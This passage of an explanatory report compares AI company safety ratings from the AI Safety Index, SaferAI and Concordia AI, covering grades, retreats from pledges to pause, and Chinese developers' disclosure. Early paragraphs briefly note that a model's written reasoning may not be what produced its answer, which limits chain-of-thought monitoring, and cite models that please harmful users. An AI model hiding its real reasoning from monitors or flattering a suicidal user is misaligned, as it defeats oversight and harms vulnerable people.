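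Reviewers also doubted the main research methods. Companies hope to use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to discover whether a model has dangerous aims, but one reviewer objected that "detection is not prevention". That is true, but a reliable detector would still be valuable if the company had promised to stop whenever it found a problem. Reviewers had similar doubts about chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a company reads the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, because that reasoning may not be what produced the answer.

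One reviewer objected to alignment itself, the effort to make a model do what people intend, arguing that some of the largest harms so far involved models that were too willing to please. A chatbot that agrees with a suicidal user and a model that obeys a hacker are both doing what someone asked. Alignment research usually aims at something better than obedience, so this is more a criticism of how companies apply it than of the goal.

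The domain is arguably unfair, because nobody outside the companies has a proven plan for controlling such systems either, so the low grades partly reflect how hard the problem is. The panel would presumably answer that a company without a plan should not be racing to build them. Grades in this domain have also improved slightly. Anthropic and OpenAI each moved up a step from a D in the winter edition, even as reviewers accused the industry of going backwards.

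### Three failing companies

xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral arrived at an F in different ways. xAI has a framework and publishes some dangerous-capability tests, so it is ahead of DeepSeek and Mistral on both counts. Reviewers found "gaping holes" in the tests, which include nothing on whether its model could automate AI research. They saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and nothing in xAI's procedures connects the crossing of a threshold with a decision about release. In Current Harms and in Governance and Accountability it failed outright.

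DeepSeek has neither a framework nor published tests for dangerous capabilities, and it did not answer the Institute's survey. DeepSeek and Z.ai both received an F in Risk Assessment, Existential Safety, and Governance and Accountability. Z.ai passed mainly because of its C- for Current Harms, so whether a Chinese company passed depended heavily on how its model behaved in tests. The Institute says the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflect Chinese regulation.

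Mistral failed every category except Information Sharing. It had no safety framework and scored poorly on safety benchmarks, and reviewers called it the company most dismissive of the risks of frontier AI.

### The retreat from pledges to pause

A pledge to pause is probably the most demanding promise a safety framework can contain. Suppose that Northlight, the invented company, has promised to stop developing a model if it cannot make the model safe, then adds that it will only consider stopping if its main rivals follow similar rules. If its next model fails the safety test and a main rival has no such rule, Northlight may carry on, even though its tests and thresholds are as strict as before.

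The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by adding conditions. The evidence is strongest for Anthropic, which replaced its framework with version 3.0 in February 2026. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor's report at the time, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and the newsletter Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* both agree with the panel's account.

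The evidence against the other three companies is thinner because it comes from a single reviewer. That reviewer wrote that OpenAI's framework leaves room to adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do, that Google DeepMind had in effect dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had "also backslided". The Institute asks only Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse course. OpenAI's retreat may also predate the winter edition. According to an evidence sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025), the OpenAI framework that the panel graded for that edition was already the second version, dated April 2025.

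A company can defend a pledge to pause that depends on its competitors pausing too. If a careful developer stops and a careless one continues, the dangerous model still gets built, and the careful developer has less influence over how people use it. But if every company makes its pause depend on the others, none has to stop, which is why reviewers spoke of a race to the bottom. The companies' answer is a coordinated pause. By June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing down together, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Institute objects that these proposals require companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on verifiable terms, and that nobody has defined what would trigger or end the pause. The panel wants each company to commit on its own.

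Stuart Russell went further, saying on the Future of Life Institute's page that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". This seems to overstate the frameworks' terms. A clause that allows a company to continue when its rivals do is not a plan to release a system it knows to be unsafe, though Russell is right that the text no longer rules out such a release.

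Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from a C+ to a B- in the same period, although one reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The grade probably rose because the four indicators in this domain cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks, but not whether it keeps its promises from one version of its framework to the next. Anthropic's new text is detailed and provides for more outside review, and the panel rewarded that. The B- is a grade for the current document and does not show that Anthropic's commitments have become firmer.

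### Mistral's objection

The summer edition was the first to include Mistral, which came last. Asked about the result by the news agency AFP, Mistral said that the method suited closed models, whose makers keep the parameters to themselves, and "penalises" open-weight models, according to AFP's report in Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*. Mistral argued that customers decide how to adjust and deploy open-weight models and can build the safety controls their own situation requires. It also said that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

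Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, replied that he had expected Mistral to have done more, given Europe's leading role in AI regulation. "We reached out many, many times", he told AFP in the English version, NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, but Mistral, like three other companies, never answered the survey. (The English version swaps the places of two Chinese companies. Z.ai came fifth and DeepSeek eighth.)

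Mistral's complaint has some merit, since releasing a model's parameters counts against a company under the Current Harms indicator on protecting safeguards. But the effect is small. If reviewers weighted the nine Current Harms indicators equally, going from an F to an A on this one would raise Mistral's overall score by about 0.07, to about 0.40, which would still be the lowest.

Most of the grades don't depend on how a company distributes its models. Mistral could publish a whistleblowing policy or a safety framework without changing its business. AFP pointed out that the three Chinese companies also release many open-weight models, and all three ranked above Mistral. Z.ai is the most useful comparison, because it releases the parameters of its best models and still received a C- for Current Harms.

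Mistral's argument also leaves out users who want to cause harm. A bank can add its own controls to a model it downloads, but a criminal won't. Since a company cannot recall an open-weight model, testing before release is more important for Mistral than for a company that can shut off access to its servers. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, conceded in October 2026 that once such a model is out, "it's impossible to contain access". He also said he would not be comfortable in a world without open weights, which protect users from being cut off.

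Stock was speaking about Large 4, which Mistral had introduced in a preview on 6 October. It has a trillion parameters and is Mistral's largest and most capable model, and the company claims it is among the best open models for cybersecurity. Mistral released the parameters on 29 October after testing with governments and companies. According to CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*, the tests helped improve the model's performance. A dangerous-capability evaluation would instead measure how much the model would help an attacker. If Mistral has run one for Large 4, publishing the results would be the most direct way to raise its F in Risk Assessment.

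Mistral does not appear to have published a safety framework since July, and its public position has, if anything, hardened. At the end of September its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told CNBC that the American debate about AI safety had been a cover for his rivals' "negligence" and that Mistral would not slow down (Constantin, 2026, *A cover for the negligence*). Mensch may have a point about his rivals, but that does not explain why Mistral publishes so little about its own testing.

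### From the first edition to the fourth

The Institute dates the first AI Safety Index, which covered six companies, to November 2024. Two more editions followed in July and December 2025. The Chinese companies in the July 2025 edition received failing grades. In December 2025, Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D and Alibaba Cloud received a D-. By July 2026, each of the three had a D- or an F.

The last two editions are the easiest to compare because they share 35 indicators and most of the panel. The winter scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025):

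| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | -0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | -0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | -0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | -0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | -0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | -0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | -0.55 |

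The top three companies' scores hardly changed. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but its score dropped by only 0.03. When the winter edition appeared, Cumming (2025) reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that the top performers were widening the gap. Six months later, the gap between third and fourth place had narrowed from 0.91 to 0.69, mostly because Meta had improved.

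Seven of the eight companies scored lower than they had six months earlier. This may reflect changes in the Institute's measurement rather than a decline across most of the industry. The summer edition added the two new indicators, the new survey question about testers' ties to the companies, and a new panel member, Robert Trager. Its background material also covered the frontier AI laws of three American states for the first time, which may have raised reviewers' expectations. Most of the models were also new.

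The two added indicators can't explain much of the decline, because both are in Current Harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud improved and xAI had an F both times. DeepSeek fell from a D+ to a D- there, which accounts for about 0.1 of the 0.55 points it lost overall.

Risk Assessment is more revealing, because its six indicators stayed the same and six of the eight companies still got a lower grade. Anthropic and OpenAI fell from a B to a C+, and all three Chinese companies fell to an F. The Institute writes that the leaders "have maintained" their evaluation processes, so the standard probably rose. That could be legitimate, since the scale for this domain refers to the state of the art, which advances. The new question about testers' independence may also have made reviewers more critical of paid testing.

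Trager's arrival is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Suppose four people graded the domain and Trager replaced someone who had given DeepSeek a D. If he gave it an F, its average would fall by 0.25, from at least 1.0 to at least 0.75, which is still a D-. DeepSeek would end up with an F only if at least one of the other graders also gave it a lower grade than before.

The same goes for Governance and Accountability, in which Z.ai, DeepSeek and xAI all fell from a D to an F. Reviewers disagreed about how to grade companies that disclose almost nothing, so a reviewer who began grading nondisclosure more harshly could have lowered all three grades even if the companies had not changed.

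Some of the change in grades came from the companies' own actions. Meta improved in four of the six domains, which reviewers could attribute to more internal and external testing and a fuller published framework. xAI stopped answering the survey, though it had answered in earlier editions. Its grade for Information Sharing fell from a C to a D, a loss of at least 0.7 points. With equal weights, the survey would account for at most 0.4 points of that loss, so reviewers must have found other things to criticise.

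Changes in the Chinese companies' grades are much harder to attribute to the companies themselves. DeepSeek went from an F to a D and back to an F in a year, and it seems unlikely that it overhauled its safety practices twice in that time. The Institute's background section on Chinese regulation may have helped raise the Chinese companies' grades in the winter edition, but the summer edition kept that section, so it cannot explain why the grades fell again. To find out how much of the change came from the panel, the Institute could have reviewers regrade a few companies' winter evidence, undated and mixed in with the new evidence, and then compare those grades with the originals.

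## How SaferAI scores published safety frameworks

SaferAI scores a single kind of document, the published safety framework, against a fixed list of criteria and publishes its reasons for each score. The individual grades behind the AI Safety Index, by contrast, are confidential, so outsiders can rarely tell why a company's grade changed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains SaferAI's method and applies it to twelve companies. The study was issued in December 2025 and updated in 2026.

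### Criteria from older industries

SaferAI derived its 65 criteria from a risk management framework that its founder, Siméon Campos, had proposed with colleagues earlier in 2025. The framework combines practices from aviation, nuclear power and banking with newer ones from AI. The older industries became safer largely by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI companies can do the same, because some harms could be irreversible and a model's abilities may grow before anyone has built safeguards. They therefore want companies to state in advance what they will do.

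The criteria fall into four dimensions, and each dimension counts for a quarter of the total:

| Dimension | Parts and their weight within the dimension |
|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks 40%; search for unknown risks 20%; risk modelling 40% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk tolerance 35%; thresholds and pausing 65% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards 50%; continuous monitoring 50% |
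| Risk governance | Decision-making 25%; advice and challenge 20%; audit 20%; oversight 20%; culture 10%; transparency 5% |

Northlight, the invented company that tests whether its model can break into computer networks, has some of what SaferAI looks for. The number of networks the model breaks into is a "key risk indicator", a measurable sign of how dangerous the model is. The share of attack requests that Northlight's filter blocks is a "key control indicator", which measures how well a safeguard works. SaferAI wants companies to pair the two, as Northlight does by requiring the filter to block 95 per cent of attack requests once the model can break into three networks.

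Northlight lacks a risk tolerance, the greatest risk that a company is willing to accept. SaferAI would ideally like a figure, such as a less than 1 per cent chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. Without one, nobody can tell whether 95 per cent is strict enough. To estimate how much risk remains after filtering, Northlight also needs a risk model, a step-by-step account of how criminals could use the AI model's help to cause damage.

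### From criteria to a total

SaferAI gives each company 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent on each criterion. A 0 means that the framework does not mention the subject, 25 that it covers the subject partially and with few details, and 50 that it has a structured approach with important gaps. A company must meet the highest possible standard to get 100. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". On some criteria a company can earn marks in more than one way, for example by having outsiders do rigorous evaluations that it does not do itself.

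Stelling and colleagues weight each criterion by how important they think it is. The calculation is then simple:

*Dimension score = sum of (criterion score × criterion weight)*

*Overall score = sum of the four dimension scores ÷ 4*

Meta's score for risk identification shows how this works. The study's appendix contains the scores and weights:

| Part | Weight | Meta's criterion scores, combined | Result |
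|---|---|---|---|
| Known risks | 40% | 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 10 | 17.5 |
| Unknown risks | 20% | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 | 0 |
| Risk modelling | 40% | 0.4 × 50 + 0.4 × 38.75 + 0.2 × 25 | 40.5 |

*(0.4 × 17.5) + (0.2 × 0) + (0.4 × 40.5) = 23.2*

Meta scored 25 for its coverage of known risks and 10 for explaining why it leaves some out. It has no process for finding unknown risks. It did much better on risk modelling, with 50 for publishing its risk models, 38.75 for its method (a weighted average of three criteria) and 25 for outside validation. Its published score for this dimension is 23 per cent. Its scores for the other three dimensions are 27, 20 and 15, and its overall score is the average of all four, about 21 per cent.

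Google DeepMind got almost the same score for risk identification, 22 per cent, but its component scores were very different. It got 75 per cent for covering known risks, because it is the only company whose framework covers all four areas SaferAI suggests: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and AI that automates AI research. It got only 13 per cent for risk modelling.

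The two most heavily weighted criteria, covering the main known risks and justifying any omissions, each make up 5 per cent of SaferAI's overall score. A policy of pausing development when safeguards fall short makes up 3.25 per cent, and describing the company's governance structure to outsiders makes up about 0.4 per cent. Raising a company from 25 to 50 on one of the top two criteria would add 1.25 points to its total. That is more than the gap of about one point between Anthropic and OpenAI, or between Meta and Google DeepMind, so these pairs are effectively tied.

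One researcher gave the first scores for three dimensions, a second did so for governance, and two more reviewed all of them. Each of the 780 scores comes with a quotation from the framework, an explanation and a suggested improvement. A reader who thinks SaferAI was unfair to Meta can look up the passage and dispute the score, which is impossible with a confidential panel grade. But the weights and the choice between a 25 and a 50 still depend on SaferAI's judgement.

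The update introduced some inconsistencies. In the study's text, Meta leads on risk analysis with 30 per cent, but in the main results table OpenAI is first with 28 per cent and Meta second with 27. The appendix seems to contain older scores, such as a total of 35 per cent for Anthropic instead of 34. Most of these differences change a company's total by a point or less, but they are another reason not to read much into small gaps between companies.

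### The twelve scores

| Company | Home country | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | United States | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | United States | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
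| Microsoft | United States | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | United States | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | United States | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | United States | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | United States | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | South Korea | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | Canada | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

(Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to Google.)

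The median score is 18 per cent, and no company reaches 50 per cent in any dimension. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational because it draws on practices that industries such as nuclear power have had decades to develop. A score of 34 per cent means that a company is far from that standard, not that it controls a third of the risk.

No company scores above 10 per cent on looking for risks that nobody has yet identified, or on setting numerical targets for how well its safeguards against misuse must work. Northlight's 95 per cent rule would be the industry's best such target. All twelve companies get 0 for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. The median score is 6 per cent for what SaferAI calls assurance processes, which are meant to show that a model with dangerous abilities would still not cause harm.

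Some companies give numbers for the harm they want to prevent. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But neither company says what probability of such harm it would accept, so either could release a model with a one in ten chance of causing it without contradicting its own definition.

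The companies vary most on security against theft. Amazon scores 74 per cent, because its framework has nearly three pages of detail, including the encryption standards it uses. xAI says only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards" and scores 0. Naver, which describes no such measures, also scores 0.

Companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta have the highest scores on 24 of the 65 criteria. Cohere is last overall but has the clearest process for deciding which risks are most likely and most severe. A company that matched the best existing score on every criterion would get 54 per cent, three times the median. (The study also gives this figure as 51 per cent, but that calculation uses OpenAI's score as the ceiling for risk analysis. The best criterion scores in the appendix raise that ceiling to 39 per cent and the total to 54.) SaferAI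 takes this as evidence that companies could do much better with practices already in use. But it notes that smaller developers may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

G42's third place deserves more caution than the other rankings because SaferAI contributed to writing G42's framework, as it discloses in a footnote. G42 may well deserve its marks, since it has a dedicated risk committee and promises an external audit every year. Still, a company should score well when it gets help from the organization that designed the scoring, so G42's lead over Meta and Google DeepMind is weaker evidence of its merits than it seems.

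### Companies without a framework

SaferAI rates only companies that published a safety framework as they promised at the Seoul summit. Nine of the twelve rated companies are American, and none is from China or the European Union. Stelling and colleagues list eight companies that had not published a framework, including Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

SaferAI gives these eight companies no score rather than a 0. As a result, Cohere, which published a thin framework, is at the bottom of the table with 8 per cent, while Mistral does not appear in it. On SaferAI's own scale, a 0 means that the company doesn't mention the subject, so it would be logical to give a company without a framework 0 on every criterion. If SaferAI did this for all eight, the median would fall from 18 to about 10.5 per cent.

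Leaving out companies without a published framework is defensible, because a company may show its framework only to a regulator, as the European Code of Practice allows, and a 0 would wrongly suggest that it had none. But the omission makes the industry look more careful than it is, and it gives a company that wants to avoid a bad score a reason to publish nothing. The AI Safety Index is better for comparing companies because it gives Mistral an F for Safety Frameworks, which at least makes the absence visible.

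### Why some scores fell

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, used a scale of 0 to 5, on which a grade above 4 meant strong risk management. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI's post about the system, concluded that all companies were far from that level. TIME's *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024) reported that xAI scored lowest.

The July 2025 ratings used percentages and the 65 criteria (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025). Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower than in 2024, and OpenAI overtook Google for second place. Much of that change may come from the method. In 2024 SaferAI counted all of a company's public documents, including research papers and system cards, but by 2025 it counted only the frameworks. Campos said that Google had done some good safety research but made few solid commitments,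 so the new method would lower its score.

Stelling and colleagues had three reasons for narrowing the scope to published frameworks. A framework is a lasting commitment, whereas a research paper may describe a single experiment. Large companies publish more, so counting everything would favour them. System cards differ too much in detail, even within one company, for consistent scoring. These are good reasons, but the change in scope means that the 2024 grades are not comparable with the later percentages.

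The ratings from July 2025 onwards are comparable, and they have hardly changed:

| Company | July 2025 | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 18% | 16% |

Only xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during SaferAI's analysis. Whenever a company changed its framework, SaferAI rechecked the other companies' scores for consistency, which probably explains why Anthropic's and Meta's scores each fell by one point.

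xAI's two-point fall has a clearer cause. In February 2025 its draft framework committed the company to having outside experts test its safeguards. The August version says only that xAI "may" give outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. The draft also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, and this too became something that xAI "may" do. SaferAI lowered its marks for outside checks, escalation and information sharing.

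The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, which SaferAI compared with the second, also became vaguer in several places. The older text defined one threshold for automated AI research as roughly doubling the pace of progress from 2020 to 2024, while the new one refers to "historical rates". Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function". The new version also lets the company justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models.

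Yet Google DeepMind's total stayed at 20 per cent. SaferAI links the changes to four criteria that together make up about 7 per cent of the overall score. Even a drop from 50 to 25 on all four would have lowered the total by less than two points, and small gains elsewhere could have offset that loss. A reader who looks only at the total would miss the retreat, which SaferAI's comparison of the two texts shows much better.

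Anthropic's score is for a framework that is no longer in force. SaferAI rated version 2.2, from May 2025, which still contained the promise to pause that version 3 dropped. Version 2.2 scored 50 per cent on the pause criterion. If Anthropic scored 0 there and everything else stayed the same, its total would fall by about 1.6 points, just enough to put it behind OpenAI. Anthropic published a long explanation of the change, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with the unexplained revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind.

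### How other assessments differ

The AI Safety Index's domain on frameworks ranks the five American companies in the same order as SaferAI does, except that Google DeepMind and Meta swap places. The Index's scores are much higher, though. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave Anthropic a B-, while SaferAI found that the company meets about a third of its standard. The panel graded a newer version of Anthropic's framework than SaferAI did.

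Whether Meta or Google DeepMind ranks higher depends on what the rater counts. Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, which looks at much more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead because its framework has more explicit promises on risk modelling and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". A single scoring decision could account for that one-point gap, so it is weak evidence that Meta has the better framework and no evidence that Meta is the safer company.

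METR found that eight of the twelve frameworks state conditions for halting development, but SaferAI gave no company more than 50 per cent for its policy on pausing, and gave most of them 25 or less. OpenAI, for instance, promises to halt development at its Critical threshold but says nothing about withdrawing a model already on the market. xAI says that it "may" temporarily shut a system down if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". SaferAI's scores help to identify the companies in METR's count whose conditions are quite weak.

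*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, came before SaferAI's 65 criteria. They describe frameworks as having four main components (risk identification, assessment, mitigation and governance), which closely match SaferAI's dimensions. Their rubric has only seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and they did not apply it to any company, so there is no ranking to compare with SaferAI's.

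SaferAI objects that broad criteria such as robustness leave open which practices would satisfy them. This is fair, since two graders could easily interpret robustness differently. But a broad criterion lets a grader ask whether a framework would work. SaferAI mostly checks whether a framework describes the right processes, so a company could score well for thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model in time. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They expect frameworks that score well on their criteria to also do well on the rubric, but someone would have to grade the same twelve frameworks with both to find out.

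The University of California, Berkeley, produced another risk-management assessment in April 2026. According to eWeek, it covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, among others. All three also appear in SaferAI's table, so readers could in principle check the two assessments against each other.

### Promises and practice

The most serious objection to SaferAI's ratings is that they score a company's written promises, which the company can break. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (also called a system card), even though its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. SaferAI gives xAI 25 per cent for sharing such results but 75 per cent, the joint highest score, for telling the public which risks it faces. The second score accurately describes the framework, but it would mislead anyone who took it to describe the company.

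A company with careful engineers but a short, cautious legal document would score badly. Microsoft's 7 per cent for risk identification, the joint lowest score, doesn't show whether its staff think about risks. Stelling and colleagues admit that they may underrate companies of this kind and overrate those with detailed promises and poor follow-through. They also accept that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputation.

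SaferAI responds that its criteria cover only things a company should put in writing. Frameworks exist partly so that regulators, investors and the public can judge a company's plans before anything goes wrong, and a practice that nobody outside can see doesn't serve that purpose. On this view, a low score reflects a real failing even if the company is careful in private. SaferAI also rewards companies for committing to independent audits, since an auditor could check whether a company keeps its promises, and it hopes that laws will help. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear.

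This is a convincing defence of rating frameworks as tools of accountability, but it doesn't help much in judging which company is safest. SB 53 may even make the scores harder to raise. SaferAI gives more points for precise promises, but a court could also tell more easily when a company had broken one, so a cautious lawyer would advise a company to write "may" instead of "will". Companies also have a better reason for vague wording. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards.

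Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks work better as tools for companies' own learning than as promises to the public. The Index's panel came to a similar view from a wider range of evidence. In the winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers saw a "persistent gap" between companies' published frameworks and their practices. But the panel also relies mostly on what companies publish, so it can find broken promises only when there is public evidence of them, as there was with the missing Grok 4 report.

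## What Concordia AI's reports show about Chinese developers

SaferAI did not score any Chinese companies, and all three in the AI Safety Index received a D- or an F. Neither result shows much about what Chinese developers do. Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* reports describe this in more detail. They survey policy, research, expert opinion and company practice without grading anyone.

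The newest edition came out on 14 July 2026 with an interactive companion website. Earlier editions date from October 2023, May 2024 and 2025. Concordia covers the months between editions in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, and published four numbered briefs in September and October 2026.

The method is easiest to follow in Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a set of 107 slides. Its chapters cover technical research, international diplomacy, domestic policy, the practices of companies and industry bodies, experts' views and public opinion. Kwan Yee Ng listed the same subjects in *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on the 2025 edition.

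The Chinese term for AI safety, 人工智能安全, also means AI security, the protection of AI systems from attack. In the 2024 edition, Concordia covered only safety, including the misuse of models for cyberattacks or weapons. It left out the protection of model parameters from theft, which SaferAI scores, and autonomous weapons, although the AI Safety Index has an indicator for military use.

### Counting safety papers

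For the 2024 edition, Concordia collected papers and preprints on frontier AI safety from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It kept only work on large models or on AI for scientific research, which made the set clearly defined but excluded many relevant papers on smaller models. Concordia then sorted the papers into alignment, robustness against attacks, wider risks such as misuse in science, and monitoring, which includes dangerous-capability evaluations.

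To find the leading research groups, Concordia AI looked at the last two or three names on each paper, since those people had probably guided the research. It counted a group as "key" if at least one member was listed in that position on three or more papers. Eleven groups qualified, down from 13 in October 2023, because Concordia had tightened its criteria, not because interest had fallen. It removed five groups with too few recent papers, merged two at Tsinghua University and added four.

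Concordia counted an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the latest six months, up from six a month in the previous seven. By mid-2026 its database listed 50 to 60 a month, according to *Nathan Goes to China*, an account of a trip to China from the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The podcast describes a more than tenfold rise from a couple of papers a month in 2023. The rise from Concordia's earlier figure of six a month is eight- to tenfold.

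The number of papers is a poor measure of how companies behave, though, because most of the key groups in 2024 were in universities. Concordia named eight groups with a senior researcher who had won or come close to winning a best-paper award, or who ranked among the top 2 per cent of scientists in their field. Only two of the eight were at companies (ByteDance and Microsoft). Concordia took these honours as a sign that the groups would do good safety research, but acknowledged that such measures are incomplete and lagging. A prize for earlier work is weak evidence that a group will do good safety research, and it doesn't show that any company uses the results.

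By May 2024 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory had published SALAD-Bench, a benchmark with more than 200 questions on subjects such as biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and malware. Researchers at Tianjin University had published tests for power-seeking and self-awareness. Chinese companies have therefore had tools for at least basic tests of severe risks for more than two years, so a lack of tools can't explain why they publish so few results.

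### Seventeen signatories and 857 models

In 2025 Concordia reported in *AI Safety in China #19* that 17 Chinese companies had endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments through the country's AI Industry Alliance. Far fewer had signed the Seoul commitments.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in both countries. China Media Project, a research group, quoted him in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) and agreed that a consensus was worth hoping for. But it objected that the Communist Party's goals constrain Chinese companies, and that the state's safety standards also test for political content. Ten of the 17 signatories had given input on those standards. A company could therefore make its model "safer" under the standards by having it refuse to discuss certain political subjects, without reducing the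 risk of a cyberattack.

By July 2026 the commitments had not led to a published safety framework from Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Z.ai.

Published test results are almost as rare. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the researchers could match a published safety result to the specific model for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent. Only nine models had a result at or before launch. The companies were Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, plus six that are not in the AI Safety Index: ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun.

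SemiAnalysis's counting method makes the 3.6 per cent figure low. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), an Arabic news report on the study, explains that SemiAnalysis did not count a main model's result for its other sizes and versions. If Northlight, the invented company, released a model in ten sizes and published tests of only the largest, its share would be 10 per cent. SemiAnalysis also counted 116 research models, and some of the releases date from 2021 and 2022, before any company had a safety framework. It warned against ranking companies by their shares, because companies name versions differently, and against treating a missing result as proof that nobody ran a test. It gave no comparable figure for American companies, so the 3.6 per cent doesn't show that Chinese companies publish less than American ones.

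Concordia AI also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests spanning cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding is stronger because it doesn't depend on how one counts releases, and it agrees with the evidence in the AI Safety Index.

### What individual companies have done

In August 2026 Z.ai took a precaution of the kind that safety frameworks call for. It delayed releasing the parameters of its new model, GLM-5.3, because of the cybersecurity risk, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes, and offered to scan open-source code for flaws. The model was nearly as good at hacking as American models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It was used to find vulnerabilities in software including the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs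 much of the internet. Concordia covered the staged release of GLM-5.3 in its brief of 10 September.

The delay gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers can run the model on their own computers. Some risk remains because, as Z.ai acknowledged, the company cannot control how people modify the model once the parameters are public. Z.ai hasn't published a threshold, so outsiders can't tell which test result leads to a delay or whether the next model will get the same treatment.

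Z.ai also published a list of the vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had identified, which it said were already public. It later removed the list from its website, which now says that future findings will appear in state vulnerability databases. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, takes this as evidence that the government controls the channels for disclosure even when a laboratory wants to disclose something. Keeping vulnerability reports in official databases can also be good security practice, so the removal alone is weak evidence of secrecy.

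Concordia's 2024 edition identified a key research group at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, included a paper by ByteDance's Responsible AI team, on making a model forget what it has learned, in its list of the best machine learning safety papers of 2023. In October 2026 Concordia reported that ByteDance had a new safety department. How much the department matters depends on whether it can delay a release. The AI Safety Index doesn't cover ByteDance, so no panel has examined how much power its safety staff have.

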